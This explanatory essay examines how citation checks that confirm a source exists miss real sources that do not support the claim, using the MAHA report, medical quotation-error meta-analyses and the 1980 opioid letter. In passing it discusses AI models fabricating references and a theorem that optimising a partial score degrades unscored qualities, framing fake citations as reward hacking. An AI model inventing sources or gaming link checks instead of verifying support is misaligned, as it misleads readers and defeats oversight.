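# When a check confirms that a source exists but not what it says

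## What a citation check can and cannot establish

A citation lets a reader trace a claim to the evidence for it. Journal articles, court filings and encyclopaedia entries use citations, and so does much of what AI systems now write. An existence check tests whether the cited source is real and can be found, for example whether a link opens. A support check tests whether the source backs the specific claim attached to it. A reviewer who runs only the existence check and then treats the citation as good is doing partial verification, which means checking some properties of an output and acting as if all the properties that matter had passed.

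In late May 2025 the White House was revising the references in a children's health report from its "Make America Healthy Again" Commission. After the revisions, the reference for the report's claim that recess and physical education have steadily declined since the 1970s was "School recess and group classroom behavior", a 2009 article by Barros, Silver and Stein in the journal *Pediatrics*. The bibliographic details are correct, and the reference includes a DOI, a permanent identifier that links to the article online. Reporters at the news outlet NOTUS checked the article against the claim. The study compares the classroom behaviour of eight- and nine-year-olds who get daily recess with that of children the same age who do not, so it does not support a claim about how recess has changed over fifty years.

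That reference was a correction. The earlier version had credited the same three authors with a different study, which they did not write. Officials corrected the details, but the claim remained as unsupported as before. Seven other references in the original report were to works that did not exist, and officials replaced them with other studies or news articles. Dyer (2025) observed in *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report*, a BMJ news article, that the new links mostly lead to real articles that do not necessarily support the claims. Most of the new references would therefore pass a check that only confirms a source exists.

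### Five questions in order of cost

A full check of a citation has to answer five questions, each usually dearer than the one before:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Is it the work that the reference names?
3. Is it on the topic of the claim?
4. Does it support this claim?
5. Is the source itself right?

A short program can check whether a web link leads to a real page. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) released an 83-line program for this in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. It requests the address and reads the server's status code. If the code means "no such page", the program looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. If there is a copy, the page once existed but has since gone; if there isn't, the address was probably made up. The check is easy to automate because it doesn't require interpreting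 the page or the claim that cites it. But paywalls, blocks on automated visitors and ambiguous replies left 10–20% of links undecided. When the researchers tested 600 of those with a real browser, 89% were live or blocked but accessible.

A check identifies a source by comparing the reference's title, authors, venue and year with a catalogue record. *CiteAnchor* (2026), a system for detecting invented references, uses fixed rules for clear matches and clear contradictions, and a language model for the rest. Some cases need judgement because a record with a missing field can neither confirm nor refute that part of the reference, and two versions of the same paper can legitimately have different years.

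A person or a language model can usually tell from the title and abstract whether a source is on topic, but an on-topic source may not support the claim it is cited for. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) reports many such cases. The organisation, which brings in about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia, had been spot-checking their work mainly to make sure that the cited sources were real. In summer 2025, about half its staff spent a month reading 178 articles that detection software had flagged as AI-written. They expected invented sources but found them in only 7% of the articles. In more than two-thirds, a plausible sentence cited a real, relevant-sounding source that did not contain the information. The spot-checks had therefore been aimed at the less common problem in these articles. The figures are shares of articles, not of citations, and the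 articles were already under suspicion, so they give no rate for AI text in general.

Checking whether a source supports a claim requires reading the source. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a statement *s* as attributable to a passage *P* if an ordinary hearer would affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". In the paper's example, the passage gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release of his first solo album in November 1968. The passage supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, but the reader has to work out his age from the dates. A search for matching words would miss this support. It would also accept the recess citation, because the claim and the article are both about recess.

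The reader must also find the right passage. This reader can be a person or a model judge, a language model that grades outputs, here by deciding whether a source supports a claim. A researcher who had checked citations in this way told Times Higher Education that the work was hugely time-consuming, partly because references generally lacked page numbers. *SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) notes that tools that match references against databases can detect wrong details and non-existent works but cannot tell whether a claim reflects its source. It adds that systems that do look at content typically stop at the abstract. Wiki Education has moved part of the work to the writer. *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (Wiki Education, 2026) explains that contributors whose text the software flags must now quote the paragraph behind each claim.

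Whether a source supports a claim is not always a yes-or-no question. Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025), in *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, showed 2,648 authors a real citation of their own work. Of those who thought the citation oversimplified their work, 43.7% still called the citation appropriate. Two careful readers can disagree about such a case, but not about whether the article exists.

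Reading a source is not enough to establish whether it is right. That takes other evidence, such as data, replications and the judgement of people who know the field. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid ruling on whether statements are true and leave the quality of the source to other measures. A claim can match its source and still be false because the source is bad. The health commission's report cites a real paper that a judge had rejected as "junk science", according to NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites a Paper Criticized as ‘Junk Science’ on Pesticides*. A claim can also be true even if the cited source doesn't support it. Recess may well have declined since the 1970s, but a comparison of classroom behaviour is not evidence of that.

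Law has a close parallel. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese legal research reports, sorts failures into existence, fidelity and applicability. Applicability is a separate category because a real authority, even if reported accurately, may not apply to the matter at hand.

### Names for the defects

A *fabricated reference* cites a work that does not exist. The commission's report listed the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as first author of such a work, and she told NOTUS that it was not a real paper by her or her colleagues. A *citation error* is a mistake in a reference's bibliographic details, such as a wrong year, name or page.

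The line between a citation error and a fabricated reference can be unclear. *CiteAudit* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) counts a reference as hallucinated if no authoritative record matches all its essential fields, but ignores minor formatting slips. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) treats a discrepancy as an ordinary error if the details still point to the same work, and as a fabrication if they identify a different real one. Studies can therefore report different counts of "fake references" simply because they define them differently.

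An *unsupported citation* is a citation of a real source that does not back the claim attached to it. People who study human-written science call this a *quotation error*, whether or not the author quoted any words. The name is unfortunate because it sounds like "citation error", which is a different problem. In a quotation error the source is easy to find but lacks the evidence, whereas a citation error may only make good evidence hard to find.

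A quotation error is *major* if the source fails to support the claim or contradicts it, and *minor* if the inaccuracy leaves the main point intact. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), a study of automated checking, classes four situations as major: the source is unrelated, is on a related topic but doesn't address the claim, is misreported, or contradicts the claim. It classes overstating a source that gives some support as minor. Other scales classify errors differently. According to the review of earlier work by Wakeling and colleagues, a 2013 scheme by Luo and colleagues treats misquoted numbers as minor, whereas *Understanding before verifying* would grade inaccurately reported values as major.

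An *empty citation* cites a work that only repeats a claim from another source and offers no evidence of its own. It passes a quick support check because the cited work states the claim, but the reader still has to look elsewhere for the evidence. A *research agent* is an AI system that searches for and reads sources over many steps, then writes an answer or report with citations.

### The arithmetic of partial verification

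Suppose that a set of *N* citations contains *F* fabricated references and *U* real but unsupported ones. A perfect existence check finds every one of the *F* and none of the *U*. The share of defects it catches is

F / (F + U)

and the share of bad citations among those that pass is U / (N − F).

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 citations, 10 are fabricated and 160 point to real sources that don't support the claims citing them. A check that only confirms that sources exist catches the 10 fabrications, about 6% of the 170 defects. Of the 990 citations that pass, 160 are still defective, or 16.2%, compared with 17% before the check.

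A citation picked at random from the original thousand has an 83% chance of being sound. If it passes a flawless existence check, that chance rises to 83.8%.

The result depends on the mix of defects. The figures in the table are invented, and only the proportions change while the total stays at 170 defects.

| Fabricated | Unsupported | Share of defects caught | Bad citations among those that pass |
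|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 160 | 6% | 16.2% |
| 85 | 85 | 50% | 9.3% |
| 160 | 10 | 94% | 1.2% |

An existence check catches most defects when a writer mostly invents sources, but few when the writer mostly misreads them. It therefore becomes less useful as writers invent fewer sources. If the 10 fabricated references fell to 1 and nothing else changed, a perfect existence check would catch only 1 of 161 defects. A better link-checker would not improve that result, because the formula already assumes a perfect one. A careless reader who spotted only half of the 160 unsupported citations would find 80 defects, eight times the 10 that the existence check originally caught.

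Deciding which row is realistic requires data. The 160 is plausible for human writing, since the authors Wakeling and colleagues surveyed judged 16.6% of the citations inappropriate. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical questions for AI agents, audits existence and support separately because there, too, a cited source can exist without supporting the claim.

### What a pass does to the reader

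The 160 bad citations left in the text are one harm, and unwarranted confidence is another. That confidence would do harm even if the reader never relied on any of the 160, because it makes people look less closely at everything else.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on 4,927 people representative of the US adult population. Participants read AI-generated search answers that had valid reference links, invented and broken ones, or none. Links raised trust in the answers and willingness to share them, and invented links did so as much as valid ones.

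Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and attached zero, one or five citations to each answer. Some citations were relevant, and others came at random from earlier participants' questions. People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though they trusted answers with random citations less than those with relevant ones. They checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, just under 10%, and "checking" meant only moving the mouse over the citation number to see the address. When they checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. This is somewhat reassuring, although the people who checked may already have been doubtful.

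Both experiments measured the effect of including links. No participant saw a notice that the citations had passed a check. It is reasonable to infer that a "verified" mark would add to that effect, since it gives readers another reason not to open the source.

### Selecting for the cheap check

Using the existence check to select writers, human or machine, whose links always open does not necessarily lead to better-supported claims. The check cannot distinguish a writer who read every source from one who copied addresses from a page of search results. Both score 100%, and copying is far less work. When Rao and colleagues gave three commercial models their link-checking program, the share of links that failed to open fell below 1%, but the procedure did not require the models to compare any claim with its source.

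Support can also get worse when a check covers only existence. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but scores an agent on only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute means less of the others. They prove that if the agent's optimisation settles at some point, every unscored attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the agent could still raise its score by moving resources from an unscored attribute to a scored one, so it would not yet have settled.

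The theorem may not fully apply to citations. It requires a score that can keep rising, but the share of links that open stops at 100%, after which neglecting whether sources support the claims brings no further gain. A count of working links has no such ceiling. The theorem also requires the attributes to compete, and a writer who visits each page may well do better on both. It is therefore safer to conclude only that passing the easier check for working links more often is no evidence of doing better on the harder check for support.

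People sometimes choose answers by the number of citations. In *Search Arena* (2025), where users compared answers from AI systems with web search, irrelevant citations raised a response's appeal almost as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. By contrast, *SciArena* (2025), a platform where researchers vote between scientific answers, reports a clear preference for correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed those votes and found a preference for more varied sources but fewer citations overall. These researchers knew the subject and had access to the cited sources, unlike most people choosing between two chatbot answers. Developers can also build the distinction between a source that exists and one that supports the claim into training, as *DR Tulu* (2025) does by rewarding working links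 and supported claims separately.

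## Medical journals: how often a real source does not support the claim

In 1985, in what was probably the first study of its kind, de Lacey, Record and Wade checked 300 references from six medical journals by reading each source and comparing it with the text that cited it. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) reports that 15% of the references contained quotation errors, and that the researchers considered 6.3% seriously misleading. One article claimed that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but cited sources that did not mention the syndrome. Another referred to "42 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

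Researchers have since repeated the exercise dozens of times, mostly one medical specialty at a time, and three reviews have pooled the results. The articles they checked date from 1984 to 2022, so the error rates are for articles written almost entirely without AI.

### How researchers count the errors

A team chooses a few journals, usually in its own specialty, and draws references at random from their articles. It gets the full text of each source and decides whether the source supports the sentence that cites it. If not, the team grades the error as major or minor. In the more careful studies, two people do this independently and compare grades. Of the 28 studies that Jergas and Baethge reviewed, 25 used some form of random selection, but only 15 had at least two independent raters. The samples are small because checking takes so much reading. Half the studies covered fewer than 165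 references.

Jergas and Baethge excluded references from the denominator if their bibliographic details were so bad that nobody could find the source. Their error rate therefore covers only citations that had already passed an existence check.

*Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) gives examples of how teams grade citation errors. One article cited a paper by Lowe for the claim that alcohol raises the risk of oesophageal cancer, but the paper is about treatment and never discusses causes. Another article said that blood lead levels in its human subjects were below those usually associated with poor kidney function, but cited a study of rats whose kidney problems had persisted after their lead levels fell to normal. The teams graded both errors as major. They graded a third error as minor, in which an article reported no link between serum retinol (vitamin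 A in the blood) and cancer but cited a study of breast cancer only. A stricter reader might call that error major too, since it extends evidence about one cancer to all cancers.

Other sentences are hard to grade. An article may say that psychiatrists have long debated some question and cite a few contributions to the debate. Strictly, those papers are examples of the debate and do not show how long it has lasted. Mertens and Baethge accepted such citations as correct in an earlier study, and Jergas and Baethge conclude that most other teams did the same.

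The usual measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) reports an average kappa of 0.73 across the seven studies that gave one, which is good agreement by the usual conventions.

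A kappa of 0.73 still leaves a lot of room for dispute. If two raters each judge 17% of citations to be wrong, they would agree on about 72% of citations by chance alone (0.17² + 0.83²). A kappa of 0.73 then means that they agree on about 92%. They disagree about nearly 8 citations in every 100, although each found only 17 errors. Much of the disagreement is probably about minor errors. Reddy and colleagues, the only team in the 2015 review to report agreement separately by grade, had a kappa of 0.26 for minor errors.

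### From 25.4% to 16.9%

Jergas and Baethge pooled 28 studies covering 7,321 references and estimated that 25.4% had quotation errors (95% confidence interval 19.5% to 32.4%). They estimated that 11.9% had major errors and 11.5% had minor errors. They wrote that about six references would be completely wrong in an article with 50.

Two years later Mogull calculated an error rate of 14.5%, mainly by using a different denominator. Most teams had drawn their sample from reference lists but counted errors in the text, where an article often cites the same reference more than once. Four studies reported both numbers, with a total of 1,470 in-text citations to 888 references, or 1.66 citations per reference. Mogull used that ratio to estimate the number of in-text citations in studies that had not reported it. His 15 studies contained 804 errors, which gives a rate of 24.1% when divided by the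 3,337 references but 14.5% when divided by an estimated 5,535 in-text citations.

In 2025 Baethge and Jergas added 18 new studies to their own earlier review and adopted the same kind of denominator. The update covered 46 studies and 32,074 "quotations", the field's word for in-text citations, although some studies supplied only a count of references. They estimated that 16.9% of quotations were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). The rate was 8.0% for major errors and 7.8% for minor ones. Secondary quotations, the review's term for empty citations, made up 5.3%. The parts do not add up to the total because each figure pools only the studies that reported it.

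| Review | Studies | Errors divided by | Total | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge (2015) | 28 | Mostly references | 25.4% | 11.9% |
| Mogull (2017) | 15 | In-text citations, partly estimated | 14.5% | 9.4% |
| Baethge and Jergas (2025) | 46 | In-text citations, partly estimated | 16.9% | 8.0% |

Baethge and Jergas's estimate of the total error rate fell from 25.4% to 16.9% because they changed the denominator, not because medical writers became more careful. When they recalculated the 28 older studies with the new denominator, they got 17.0%. In November 2026, *How Are Citations Wrong?*, by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, still gave 25.4% as the total error rate in the medical literature.

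Baethge and Jergas fitted a line to the error rates by the year of the articles checked. The slope was −0.002 a year on the log-odds scale, which is practically flat, and they conclude that quotation accuracy has not improved in four decades, including the most recent one. However, the confidence interval for the slope, −0.03 to 0.02, is consistent with a slow change over ten years from a rate of 16.9% to anywhere between about 13% and about 20%.

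All the major-error rates in the table are shares of everything checked, not shares of the errors. The two are easy to confuse. *Quotation Inaccuracy in Medicine*, Baethge and Jergas's abstract for the Peer Review Congress, gives a total error rate of 16.9% and then reports that "Of these, 8.0%" were major inaccuracies. Read literally, that would make major errors 8.0% of 16.9%, or about one quotation in 74. The real figure is about one in 12 or 13, and roughly half of all errors are major. Mogull does report major errors as a share of errors (64.8%), so the 9.4% in the table was calculated by dividing his 521 major errors by all 5,535 quotations.

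### Why the estimates differ

The highest rate in the 2015 review, 83%, comes from a study of paediatric orthopaedics by Davids and colleagues, who had themselves reported 38%. They checked 200 references, which the articles cited 398 times, and found 136 errors of content and 30 secondary citations. Adding the errors and secondary citations and dividing by 200 gives 83%. Mogull left out the secondary citations and divided by 398, which gives 34.2%. Both 83% and 34.2% are recalculations from the study's counts, made without rereading the papers.

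Dividing errors by in-text citations is the better way to measure how often a reader who follows a citation will find that the source does not support the claim. But 22 of the 46 studies in the 2025 review did not report the number of in-text citations, so Baethge and Jergas estimated it from an average of 1.56 per reference. Those studies had a pooled error rate of 12.7%, against 21.5% for the other 24. The estimated denominators probably explain part of that gap, because many of the older teams recorded at most one error per reference. If an article cites a source twice and gets it wrong both times, such a team counts one error, which is then divided by an estimated 1.56 in-text citations. Mogull worried that his rate might be slightly too high, because several teams had picked the worst error for each reference. That may well exaggerate how serious the errors are, but it can't inflate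 the total error rate once the denominator includes every in-text citation, because each reference counted as an error has at least one incorrect in-text citation. Baethge and Jergas think that 16.9% is more likely too low than too high, and this seems right.

The share of articles with at least one bad citation is a different figure from the share of citations that are bad. A headline from the journal *Science*, reposted in Information for Practice's *‘Lazy’ authors?* (2025), announced that one in six scientific papers mischaracterise work they cite. The date and figure fit the survey by Wakeling and colleagues, but in that survey one in six was the share of citations. If one citation in six is wrong, nearly every paper has at least one. Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, used the correct unit, "17% of citations", in a speech quoted in Schneider's *QOTD* (2025). Wakeling and colleagues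 also confuse the two units when they describe Mogull's point about denominators. They say it concerns the number of articles with an error, but he was writing about references, which makes theirs a minor quotation error by the standards of this literature.

The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Leaving secondary citations out of the 2015 review lowers its total from 25.4% to 21.5%. The effect is larger in Smith and Cumberledge (2020), *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, which reports an error rate of 25% in 250 citations from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The researchers called about half of those errors, 12.9% of all the citations, "impossible to substantiate", and without them the rate is 12.1%. They told Times Higher Education that this category included articles that described their methods in one sentence by pointing to another paper, so nobody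 could tell whether an article had used exactly the same methods. This makes the work harder to repeat, but it differs from citing a source that lacks the finding.

The choice of studies seems to matter less. Mogull left out studies of a single journal or region because they were not meant to represent a whole field. When he added five of them back, his estimate moved from 14.5% to 14.2%. Jergas and Baethge dropped each of their studies in turn, and their estimate stayed between 23.4% and 26.3%.

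Both teams excluded studies that follow the citations of a single paper, and this choice could have made a large difference to their results. Researchers tend to pick such a paper because they have already noticed people misquoting it, as with a 1980 letter on opioid addiction that was later cited for something it did not show. In one such study, 53 of 150 citations of a hand surgery paper contained major errors. Stang and colleagues traced citations of a commentary criticizing a scale for rating the quality of studies, and found that 98% of indirect quotations presented it as supporting the scale's use. Those figures are very weak evidence of how often medical papers in general are misquoted.

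Even after these adjustments, error rates differ widely between studies. The 2025 review has an I² of 98%, which means that sampling chance explains almost none of the variation. The review's model assumes that each study has its own true error rate, spread around an average on the log-odds scale with an estimated variance of 0.493, or a standard deviation of about 0.70. Two standard deviations below the average is an error rate of about 5%, and two above is about 45%. Baethge and Jergas give a 95% prediction interval of 5% to 46%. The narrower interval of 14.1% to 20.0% describes only the uncertainty about the average. The result of a new study in another specialty is likely to fall within the wider interval.

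Some of the spread reflects real differences between journals. Mogull compared Davids and colleagues' 34.2% with the 17.9% that Luo and colleagues found in a study of foot and ankle surgery, using much the same sampling method. Two journals appeared in both studies. The teams found error rates of 22.8% and 20.0% in one, and 15.8% and 16.2% in the other. Since the teams agreed on the journals they shared, the twofold gap probably came from the ones they did not. Baethge and Jergas found only a weak correlation between higher impact factors and lower error rates, so a journal's prestige is little guide to its accuracy.

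### What the rate means for a single paper

Wakeling and colleagues take 34 references as typical of a social science article. At 1.56 quotations per reference, such an article contains about 53 quotations. If the average rate for medicine applies, about nine of them are wrong (53 × 0.169), and about four of those are major errors (53 × 0.080). The 16.9% rate is per quotation, so multiplying it by the 34 references would undercount the errors, giving fewer than six.

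Errors are likely to cluster, so many papers may have far more or far fewer than the average of nine. If every quotation had the same independent chance of being wrong, only about one paper in 18,000 (0.831⁵³) would have no errors, which is hard to believe. Suppose instead that half of all papers come from careful writers who get 3.8% of their quotations wrong, and half from careless writers who get 30% wrong. These numbers are invented, but they keep the average at 16.9%. The careful writers' papers would then average two errors each and the careless writers' sixteen, and about 6% of all papers would have none.

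There are several reasons to expect citation errors to cluster. A writer who misunderstands a source will probably misreport it each time it comes up, and one team found an article that cited the same reference 13 times. Baethge and Jergas mention authors who revise a manuscript without updating the references. In a numbered list, one such slip could attach a whole run of citations to the wrong sources. Pavlovic, Weissgerber and colleagues (2020), in *How accurate are citations of frequently cited papers in biomedical literature?*, found more errors in review articles, in citations of older work, and where there were multiple citations. About a fifth of the inaccurate citations in their sample seemed to be copied from mistakes in earlier papers, so errors can also cluster across papers.

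Clustering makes spot checks more useful. Jergas and Baethge recommend in both of their reviews that editors and reviewers check a few citations in each manuscript. With the invented figures above, someone who checked five quotations would find at least one error in 83% of the careless papers but in only 18% of the careful ones. An editor could therefore judge fairly well which manuscripts to send back, though the check wouldn't catch every error in them.

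It is less clear how much harm the errors do. In an earlier study of psychiatric articles, Baethge judged 21% of the wrong quotations to be highly important to the paper's message, 74% to be of intermediate importance and 5% to be negligible. But Baethge and Jergas acknowledge that there is little firm evidence about the consequences for science.

### Asking the authors of the cited work

In nearly all these studies, the people judging the citations had written neither the citing article nor the source. Wakeling and colleagues instead surveyed the sources' corresponding authors, 2,648 of whom responded. They collected citations from articles published between 2018 and 2020 by five open-access publishers, removed self-citations, and sent out 127,928 invitations in mid-2022. Each author saw the whole paragraph that contained the citation.

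In the survey, 16.6% of authors judged the citation inappropriate, close to the 16.9% from medicine, but a different question in the same survey would have given a different error rate. Asked whether their article supported the statement, 62.4% of authors said fully and 29.5% partially, while 6.5% said it was unrelated and 1.6% said it contradicted the statement. Counting only the unrelated and contradicted statements as errors gives a rate of 8.1%, about the same as the rate of major errors in the medical studies. Counting partial support as an error too gives 37.6%. The researchers chose "appropriate" as the best match for earlier work. The match is slightly odd, since an author may find a citation inappropriate because another paper would have been a better one to cite, and some respondents made that complaint.

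Error rates by discipline ran from 13.1% in the physical and environmental sciences to 20.4% in engineering and technology, but the differences were not statistically significant. Wakeling and colleagues infer that earlier studies disagreed mainly because they used different methods and different standards for what counts as an error. The survey is a weak test of that because some groups were small. Only 98 respondents were engineers, so the margin of error on their rate is about eight percentage points either way. A separate psychology study by Cobb and colleagues found a similar rate. It classed 81.2% of 3,347 citations in eight journals as accurate, leaving 18.8% that were not, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues report in *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (2026).

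The purpose of a citation made more difference. Authors thought 27.2% of background citations oversimplified their work, compared with 15% of citations for a method, tool or dataset. A writer has to understand a method to borrow it, but in the opening paragraphs of an article may need only a name and a year after a familiar statement. Agreement that a citation was appropriate was 83.2% when it concerned a central element of the cited article, but 38.7% when it concerned that article's own background.

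Authors are in some ways the best judges of how their work is cited. One respondent noted that the citing article correctly described how macrophages, a type of immune cell, clear debris, but left out that the finding held only in young settings. An outside rater could easily have judged that citation accurate. But authors who have spent years on a piece of work may object to simplifications that don't harm the citing article's argument. They also have a reason to be lenient, since universities judge them by citation counts. It is hard to say which bias is stronger. Only 2% of those invited replied, and people who care about how they are cited may have been more likely to reply, although the researchers mostly blame spam filters, which would block invitations regardless of people's opinions. The survey is good evidence that the problem isn't just a product of outside raters' judgments, but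 it isn't precise enough to show whether the true rate is 12% or 20%.

Pavlovic and colleagues also consulted cited authors, in a study published in 2021, and found a lower error rate. They checked 7,438 citations of 27 highly cited articles from the medical faculty in Belgrade and a kidney and hypertension division at the Mayo Clinic, and 9.2% were inaccurate. The most common error was citing a finding that the paper did not contain. The procedure probably explains part of the difference from the survey, in which every citation went straight to an author. According to Wakeling and colleagues, three members of Pavlovic's team read each citation first and consulted the article's first author only if they suspected an error. An author could therefore clear a citation that the team had doubted, but had no chance to object to one that the team had passed. The test was also easier to meet, because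 a citation counted as accurate if the source "supported or was in accordance with" the statement. In addition, 27 highly cited articles from two institutions may not be typical of the literature.

Authors who find a bad citation of their work seldom do anything about it. In the survey by Wakeling and colleagues, 43.0% said they had never come across one, and 46.4% had but took no action. Only 11.3% of all respondents had acted, and 4.5% of early-career researchers. They usually wrote to the citing article's authors; 3.1% of all respondents had contacted a journal editor. Some thought acting was a poor use of their time, and several pointed out that academics want as many citations as they can get and have little reason to challenge one. Those who did ask for a correction described getting no reply, and one wrote that journal editors "do not care one iota to correct these mistakes".

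## A 1980 letter on opioid addiction: a real source cited for what it did not show

On 10 January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter to the editor. In *Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics* (1980), Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University Medical Center reported how many cases of addiction they had found among hospital patients. Hundreds of later articles cited the letter as evidence that patients who take opioids seldom become addicted, and most did not mention that the patients studied were in hospital. The letter is a well-documented case of writers leaving out the limits of a finding when they cite it.

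### What Porter and Jick counted

Porter and Jick searched the files of a drug-safety programme that had monitored 39,946 hospitalised medical patients, 11,882 of whom had received at least one narcotic, as opioid painkillers were then usually called. Among patients with no history of addiction, they found four cases of "reasonably well documented addiction" and considered only one major. Two of the four patients had taken meperidine, one hydromorphone and one Percodan, which contains oxycodone, the opioid later sold as OxyContin. Porter and Jick concluded that addiction is rare in medical patients with no history of it, despite the widespread use of narcotics in hospitals.

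Four in 11,882 is 0.034%, or about 3 patients in 10,000. From chance alone, the true rate could be about 1 to 9 in 10,000. The two numbers are also slightly mismatched, because the four cases exclude people with a history of addiction while the 11,882 apparently include them.

Missed cases are a bigger worry. David Juurlink, a Toronto drug-safety researcher who later studied the letter's citations, told CBS News that hospital databases in 1980 were too limited to rule out further cases, including ones that came to light after discharge. But even if the files had missed nine out of ten cases, the rate would be only about 0.3%. The letter's conclusion can therefore hold despite a good deal of undercounting, if it is read as a statement about addiction that staff could see during a hospital stay.

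The letter provides no evidence about long-term use at home. Porter and Jick gave no doses, length of treatment or definition of addiction, and Jick told the New York Times in 2003 that they had not followed patients after they left hospital. "At least one" narcotic could mean a single injection. As Slate's *Bad Footnotes Can Be Deadly* (2017) points out, these patients had restricted access to the drugs and were not going home with them. Someone with a month's supply of pills can take more than the prescribed dose, run out early and ask for more. An inpatient has little opportunity to do this, so the files would seldom show the behaviour by which doctors recognise addiction.

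### 608 citations

In June 2017 the same journal published a short letter about how the 1980 letter had been cited. Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, identified 608 citations of the 1980 letter between its publication and 30 March 2017. Two reviewers independently judged how each citing article portrayed the letter's conclusions, using an adapted version of an established scheme for classifying citations. Becker Medical Library's *Scholarly Publishing Round-up July 2017* (2017) lists the scheme's eight categories, which include affirmational, negational and perfunctory citations (roughly, those that endorse a source, dispute it or mention it in passing). The reviewers also recorded whether each article said that the patients received the drugs in hospital.

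| What the citing article did | Articles | Share of 608 |
|---|---|---|
| Used the letter as evidence that addiction is rare in patients treated with opioids | 439 | 72.2% |
| Did not mention that the patients were in hospital | 491 | 80.8% |
| Both | 322 to 439 | 53.0% to 72.2% |

The last row follows from the other two. Only 117 articles mentioned the hospital, so even if all of them were among the 439 that used the letter as evidence, the other 322 used it as evidence without mentioning the hospital. This row is the closest to a count of misuse, because an article in the first row may have described the letter accurately, and one in the second may have mentioned the letter only to criticise it.

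For comparison, Leung and colleagues looked up the 11 other stand-alone letters in the same issue and in the four issues on either side. Those letters had a median of 11 citations. Porter and Jick's letter had about 55 times as many.

Citations of the letter rose considerably after Purdue Pharma began selling OxyContin, a long-acting form of oxycodone, in January 1996. They more than doubled that year, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* (2017). By 2017, citations affirming the letter had become much less common. Easier access may have contributed to the decline. Slate notes that until 2010 the journal's online archive went back only to 1993, so anyone who wanted to read the letter needed a paper copy. The harm from prescription opioids was also obvious by 2010, which may also explain the decline.

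### One citing sentence and the five questions

The Association of Health Care Journalists quotes an article on morphine for cancer patients: "In reality, medical opioid addiction is very rare." The article's next sentence cites Porter and Jick's "study", in which only four of 11,882 cases showed psychological dependency.

The source exists and is the work the reference names. Some other articles misprinted its title as "Addiction Rate in Patients Treated With Narcotics", but a reader could still find it. It is on topic, since it concerns addiction in patients who received opioids, and the numbers are right. A checker who had only the title and the figures would probably pass the citation, because the title leaves out both the hospital and the patients' lack of a history of addiction.

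The citation fails at the fourth question, whether the source supports the claim. "Medical opioid addiction" covers everyone who takes an opioid on a doctor's orders, including people who take one at home for years, but Porter and Jick counted inpatients. The article also replaces "addiction", which they left undefined, with "psychological dependency", a term they did not use.

The fifth question, whether the source itself is right, is harder to answer. Nobody appears to have shown that the count of four was wrong, but there was little to test it against. As late as 2006, no controlled study had measured how often patients become addicted after taking opioids for acute pain.

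A citation can misstate a finding by keeping the result but dropping or changing the conditions under which it held, such as the people, the place, the length of treatment or the dose. Writers who cited the 1980 letter did not all drop the same conditions. A 1998 article claimed that a "pain population with no abuse history is literally at no risk for addiction". It kept the condition about patients' history but left out the hospital setting and changed "rare" to "no risk". A 1994 article assumed that the patients had cancer, which the letter does not mention. These errors are hard to catch by looking for matching words or numbers because so much of the original remains.

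The error is also hard to grade. If "medical opioid addiction" in the morphine article means addiction in hospital, the error is overstatement, which is minor on the scale in *Understanding before verifying*. If the phrase includes years of treatment at home, which the letter did not address, the error is major. The second reading seems better, because doctors did not need reassurance about a single dose on a ward. But some errors that count as minor in the medical studies also extend a finding beyond what the source studied, such as citing a breast cancer study for a claim about cancer in general, so an error graded as minor may still be harmful.

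### Whether the citations contributed to the opioid crisis

Leung and colleagues wrote that they "believe" the citation pattern contributed to the North American opioid crisis by helping to create a narrative that eased prescribers' worries about addiction. Juurlink, the senior author, went further in an interview with CBS News, calling the letter "the key bit of literature" that helped manufacturers convince front-line doctors. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, doubted that the letter alone had a profound effect on clinical care. They saw its use as typical of how drug companies and others influenced medicine.

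A count of citations cannot show whether they affected prescribing, because it measures what authors wrote and not what doctors prescribed. The rise in citations after OxyContin's launch is suggestive, but marketing could have increased both citations and prescriptions without either affecting the other. Authors had also probably written some of the 1996 articles before the drug went on sale, since journals often take months to publish an article. That would fit an existing movement for more aggressive pain treatment.

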